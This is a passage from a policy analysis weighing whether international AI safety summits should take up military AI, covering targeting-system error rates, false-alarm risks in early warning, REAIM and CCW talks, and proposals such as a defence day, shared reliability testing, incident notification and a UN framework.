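Supporters of inclusion also argue that some of the worst harm AI could do is military. Mathlouthi's figures for Lavender, the Israeli program that Defense Priorities also cited, show how errors could get through human review. Lavender reportedly flagged more than 37,000 people as possible targets in the first weeks of the Gaza war, and operators spent as little as 20 seconds reviewing each case. At that speed, one person could review the whole list in a little over five 40-hour weeks. If the program had been wrong about one person in twenty, the list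 would have included at least 1,850 people by mistake, and operators would have had little chance of noticing.

The figures of 37,000 people and 20 seconds come from journalists rather than an audit. They do not show how many people on the list the army attacked or how often Lavender was wrong. Lavender is the Israeli military's own system, so a safety standard for commercial models would not have applied to it. The arguments from shared models and from grave harm are both reasonable, but this example supports only the argument from grave harm.

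Escalation between states could do far more damage than a targeting error. Suppose a country uses AI to check its radar and satellite data once an hour, and the system wrongly reports a missile attack once in 10,000 checks. That error rate would be excellent in a product that answers questions about train times, but over the 8,760 hours in a year, the chance of having no false alarms is 0.9999 to the power of 8,760, or about 42%. If a rival runs an equally good system and the errors are independent, the chance that neither country has a false alarm that year is about 17%.

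Officers can check a false alarm against other evidence before anyone acts on it, but Geiss warned that "the margin for human judgment is increasingly narrow", including in nuclear matters. UN Secretary-General Guterres went further, telling the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that integrating AI with nuclear command systems was a recipe for catastrophe (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

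Leaving military harm out of civilian discussions can distort how civilian bodies describe the risks of AI. *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026), published by the UN's information centre in Brussels (UNRIC), reports that in June 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI warned of catastrophic harm from AI "either on its own or due to malicious users". That description omits an officer who follows orders and trusts a false alarm. The panel could not have included this case because its terms exclude military AI. Even so, digital ministers cannot change how an army checks its radar, and the gravity of a danger does not show which meeting should discuss it.

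### Presidents and chief executives

The AI summits attract heads of government and the chief executives of the leading AI companies. REAIM attracts mainly ministers, officers and officials, though some companies also take part. Vestner and Cleobury, in Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (July 2026), count REAIM's ability to bring in the private sector among its strengths. But UNIDIR's report for the 2026 summit still listed "structured engagement with industry" under the way ahead.

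The guest list at the New Delhi summit would have allowed a useful discussion of military AI. According to Alanoca and Okolo, the summit's best-remembered image was of the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic failing to hold hands. The following week, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its model came to a head. If the organisers had put a session on military customers into the main programme, other governments could have asked both men what limits they set and what they would do if a customer rejected those limits. The session probably would not have changed the Pentagon's mind, but the other governments would have learned something about products they might buy.

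Alanoca and Okolo give a good reason to be wary of this. They write that industry set much of the tone in New Delhi, and report the journalist Karen Hao's view that Sam Altman of OpenAI supports regulation mainly in the form of voluntary standards. Companies that sell to armed forces would have a financial interest in keeping a military text vague. But these companies negotiate with defence ministries anyway, in private, where no other government can question them.

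Heads of government also have more influence over companies than defence ministers do, because they can affect access to the whole market. In a video message to a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, President Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security, and argued that companies should have to agree to its principles before they get access to markets (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). A government could write the same condition into its defence contracts, though it would have to be willing to turn away a supplier its army wanted.

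### What another forum would cost

The military forums have produced few binding rules, so there is little that adding another forum might put at risk. After the CCW conference in November 2026, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, whose government had wanted negotiations to begin, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, was more positive, calling the result a "significant achievement", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

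The AI summits have not produced binding rules either, which weakens this argument. Moving a subject from one voluntary forum to another does not strengthen anyone's promises. HCSS, the Dutch think tank, warns that uncoordinated initiatives could entrench divisions between groups with different priorities and make shared rules even harder to agree. Vestner and Cleobury add that diplomats are tired. The UN has recently had working groups on biological weapons, cyber security and outer space, and states of every size struggle to participate fully in them.

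At an event with GC REAIM, Nakamitsu encouraged states to use every available forum to address human control of nuclear weapons. She named the General Assembly and the review process of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but not the AI summits. Diplomats can repeat a one-sentence principle in many forums without redrafting it, but detailed rules on testing suit this approach less well because two forums might write different versions.

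### Whether the refusals would follow

The United States, China and Russia all endorsed the New Delhi declaration but declined or were unable to endorse the 2026 REAIM text. An AI summit might do better if their objection is to particular forums, but presumably not if they object to discussing military AI anywhere.

The United States has objected to the UN as a forum for military AI. Vestner and Cleobury report that it voted against the UN resolution on military AI in October 2025 and argued that determining the future of AI at the UN was a gross violation of national sovereignty. It also opposed putting emerging technologies on the agenda of the UN Disarmament Commission, which then met only informally. This objection would not apply to an AI summit, which is not a UN meeting. The objection is also selective, since the United States takes part in the CCW talks, where it has a veto.

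REAIM's organisers did not invite Russia after its invasion of Ukraine, so its absence is not evidence that it refused to take part. Russia has since called REAIM "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of imposing ready-made solutions on everyone else. It could make the same accusation against the host of an AI summit, although it endorsed India's summit text.

The changes to the GGE's text in September 2026 point to a different obstacle. According to a South Korean news report, *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026), American and Russian diplomats heavily revised the text in the last 15 hours of talks and deleted wording that required AI weapons to operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. The account comes from anonymous sources, but it fits what Austria and the ICRC said about the final week. The United States and Russia both prefer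 the GGE as a forum, so they were evidently objecting to the requirement itself rather than to the venue.

Whether states refused to sign would therefore probably depend on the wording. A general sentence on human responsibility in a summit declaration could win support from the United States, China and Russia, much as the Hague text won American and Chinese support in 2023. A sentence requiring weapons to be predictable would probably lose at least the United States and Russia, and the host might lose their signatures on everything else in the declaration. For now, the risks of fully including defence outweigh the benefits, because it would mostly add signatures to promises that states have already made elsewhere.

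### Proposals short of a merger

Governments could connect the AI safety summits and the military AI forums without negotiating a joint declaration, or strengthen one set of meetings so that the other matters less. The proposals differ most in who must agree to them.

| Proposal | Who would have to agree | Could it start without the major powers? |
|---|---|---|
| A defence day beside the AI summit | The host | Yes |
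| Shared evidence on how reliable models are | Governments with safety institutes, and the developers | Partly, since many leading developers are American or Chinese |
| Notification of military AI incidents | Defence ministries, including those of rivals | Yes, between other rivals |
| A single UN forum on military AI | A majority in the General Assembly | Yes |
| Guterres's global framework | UN member states | Formally, but it would miss the leading developers' home countries |

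#### A defence day

Switzerland could add a day on defence to the Geneva summit in June 2027 without asking any other government. Kenya could use that day to report on the REAIM summit in Nairobi, which will have ended two months earlier, and the AI companies would already be in Geneva.

The main difficulty with a defence day is that presidents and chief executives could leave before it began, just as they could ignore the event at the École Militaire. Alanoca and Okolo observe that events outside the main programme have become more formal meeting places for people who work on AI ethics and safety, but they attribute this to the official summits narrowing their focus. A defence day might likewise become a way to keep an unwelcome subject out of the main programme.

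An hour on defence in the main programme would be harder to avoid than a whole day outside it. India showed that a host can schedule such a session when it gave a general a keynote. The Swiss organisers would also have to decide whether to invite groups such as 7amleh. Inviting only armies and their suppliers would repeat the part of the Paris arrangement that Mathlouthi had most reason to dislike.

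#### Shared evidence on reliability

According to UNRIC, Guterres told the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 that when countries align on how to test systems, "safety travels with the technology". Faults can spread the same way, because if a commercial model tends to misread cloudy satellite images, every army that buys it gets that weakness.

Testing for rare faults is expensive. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 checks, testers need about 30,000 checks in a row without a failure. A small country would struggle to run that many for every model it considered buying, but six safety institutes could each run 5,000 by the same method and pool the results. They could use civilian tasks, such as finding lorries in photographs, and publish how the error rate changes with weather or image quality. Each army would then run its own secret tests for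 the conditions it expects to fight in.

Such evidence would be most useful to countries that import their military AI. In *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, Irma Arguello argues that most states will buy or license these systems, and that their urgent problem is doing so without becoming dependent on the supplier. She recommends checks before a government signs a contract, including whether it will be able to audit the system. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, called for something similar for civilian models when she told the Barbados summit that a buyer's ability to cut off a model in an emergency "has to be a condition of the sale".

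Governments with safety institutes would have to agree on a testing method, and developers would have to provide access to their models. Armies would only need to read the results. Publication is the obstacle, because a list of the conditions in which a model fails to detect a lorry would also show readers how to hide one from any army that uses the model. Governments might therefore share the most sensitive results only with allies. The United States and Russia would probably also resist turning the results into a minimum standard for weapons, given what they reportedly deleted in September.

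#### Notification of incidents

At the Barbados summit, Guterres called for more openness about serious AI incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). Arguello recommends communication about incidents involving military AI. Its immediate purpose would be to make rivals' behaviour less opaque and more predictable. She does not expect it to create trust between them.

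Two kinds of notice would be useful, and they need different channels. If a drone loses its connection and flies across a border, the army that owns it has minutes to tell its neighbour that this is not an attack, which requires a line between the two armed forces. If an army discovers that a commercial model generates false grid references, other users need to know within days or weeks. The army could tell the developer or a safety institute without describing the operation in which it found the fault. The AI summits would suit this second kind of notice because developers and safety institutes already meet there.

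Rival governments have reasons not to disclose faults and incidents. An enemy can learn where to attack from a notice about a fault, and a notice about a stray drone may sound like an excuse. The planned US–Chinese incident channel is a start, but its scope is still unclear. In *From Cyberspace to AI*, Lopez Conte (2026) looks to international work on cyber security for lessons in building confidence on military AI. *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) reports that in July Geiss urged a pragmatic dialogue on AI warfare. Agreeing on what counts as an incident would be a practical first step.

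#### A single UN forum

Vestner and Cleobury want to bring the scattered military talks under a UN working group open to every state. Most governments at the June 2026 exchanges wanted a new universal process, and many favoured a working group of this kind. The group would cover all military AI but concentrate on a few topics, such as how to design systems responsibly, and produce recommendations. It would strengthen the military meetings without linking them to the AI summits, so the proposal is an alternative to including defence in those summits.

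A majority in the General Assembly could create the group, but getting the countries with the strongest armies to take it seriously would be harder. Vestner and Cleobury are almost certain that the current US administration would not engage with any UN process on military AI. They expect China, which publicly supports a new process, to be cautious about constraints on its advantages. Russia would accept a consensus-based dialogue and proposed holding it in the Disarmament Commission, which American objections had just prevented from meeting formally. Vestner and Cleobury suggest this proposal may be mischievous.

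They suggest that a consensus rule might make the United States and Russia more willing to take part. It probably would, but the CCW talks show that it would also let a single state block what the others want. A better compromise might be to let the group publish recommendations by majority vote and record which states disagreed, since the recommendations would not be binding.

Events since July have made a single forum less likely in the near future. In October the First Committee approved a "structured dialogue" on military AI, and in November the CCW's parties extended the GGE until 2028. The dialogue could become the forum that Vestner and Cleobury describe, but for at least two years it will run alongside the GGE talks it was meant to absorb.

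#### Guterres's global framework

On 23 November 2026, at the close of the Barbados summit, which the UN co-hosted, Guterres called on states to begin discussing a framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua reports that he wanted them to develop it within a year. The elements allAfrica lists include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries to carry these out.

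None of the six mentions military use. In Barbados, Guterres did call the idea of a machine choosing whom to kill "absolutely unacceptable", but he was arguing for a separate ban. At the Security Council the next day, he discussed the framework, AI targeting and nuclear command in one speech, and said the line between civilian and military technology was "blurring". He still asked for a separate treaty on autonomous weapons.

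The framework would therefore probably not cover how armies use AI. Guterres also told the Council that states must use the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue to build the cooperation it needs. The General Assembly has limited both to the non-military domain. Militaries could still benefit indirectly if independent evaluators found faults in the models they buy.

Even a civilian framework faces opposition. The United States rejects a UN role in governing AI, and 57 states voted against the Russian draft on non-military AI in the same week as Guterres's call. Guterres said that the capacity to weaponise AI was concentrated in two countries and a limited number of companies, so a framework that those two countries ignored would leave most of the danger unaddressed. He leaves office at the end of December, and his successor will have to decide how hard to press for a framework.

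In the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027, about two months before Guterres's deadline, states can reconsider the limits on the panel and the dialogue. A government that wanted the framework to include military AI could use the session to propose removing the words "non-military domain". The proposal would need a majority if it went to a vote, and it would be important to persuade China, which has favoured dealing with civilian and military AI separately.
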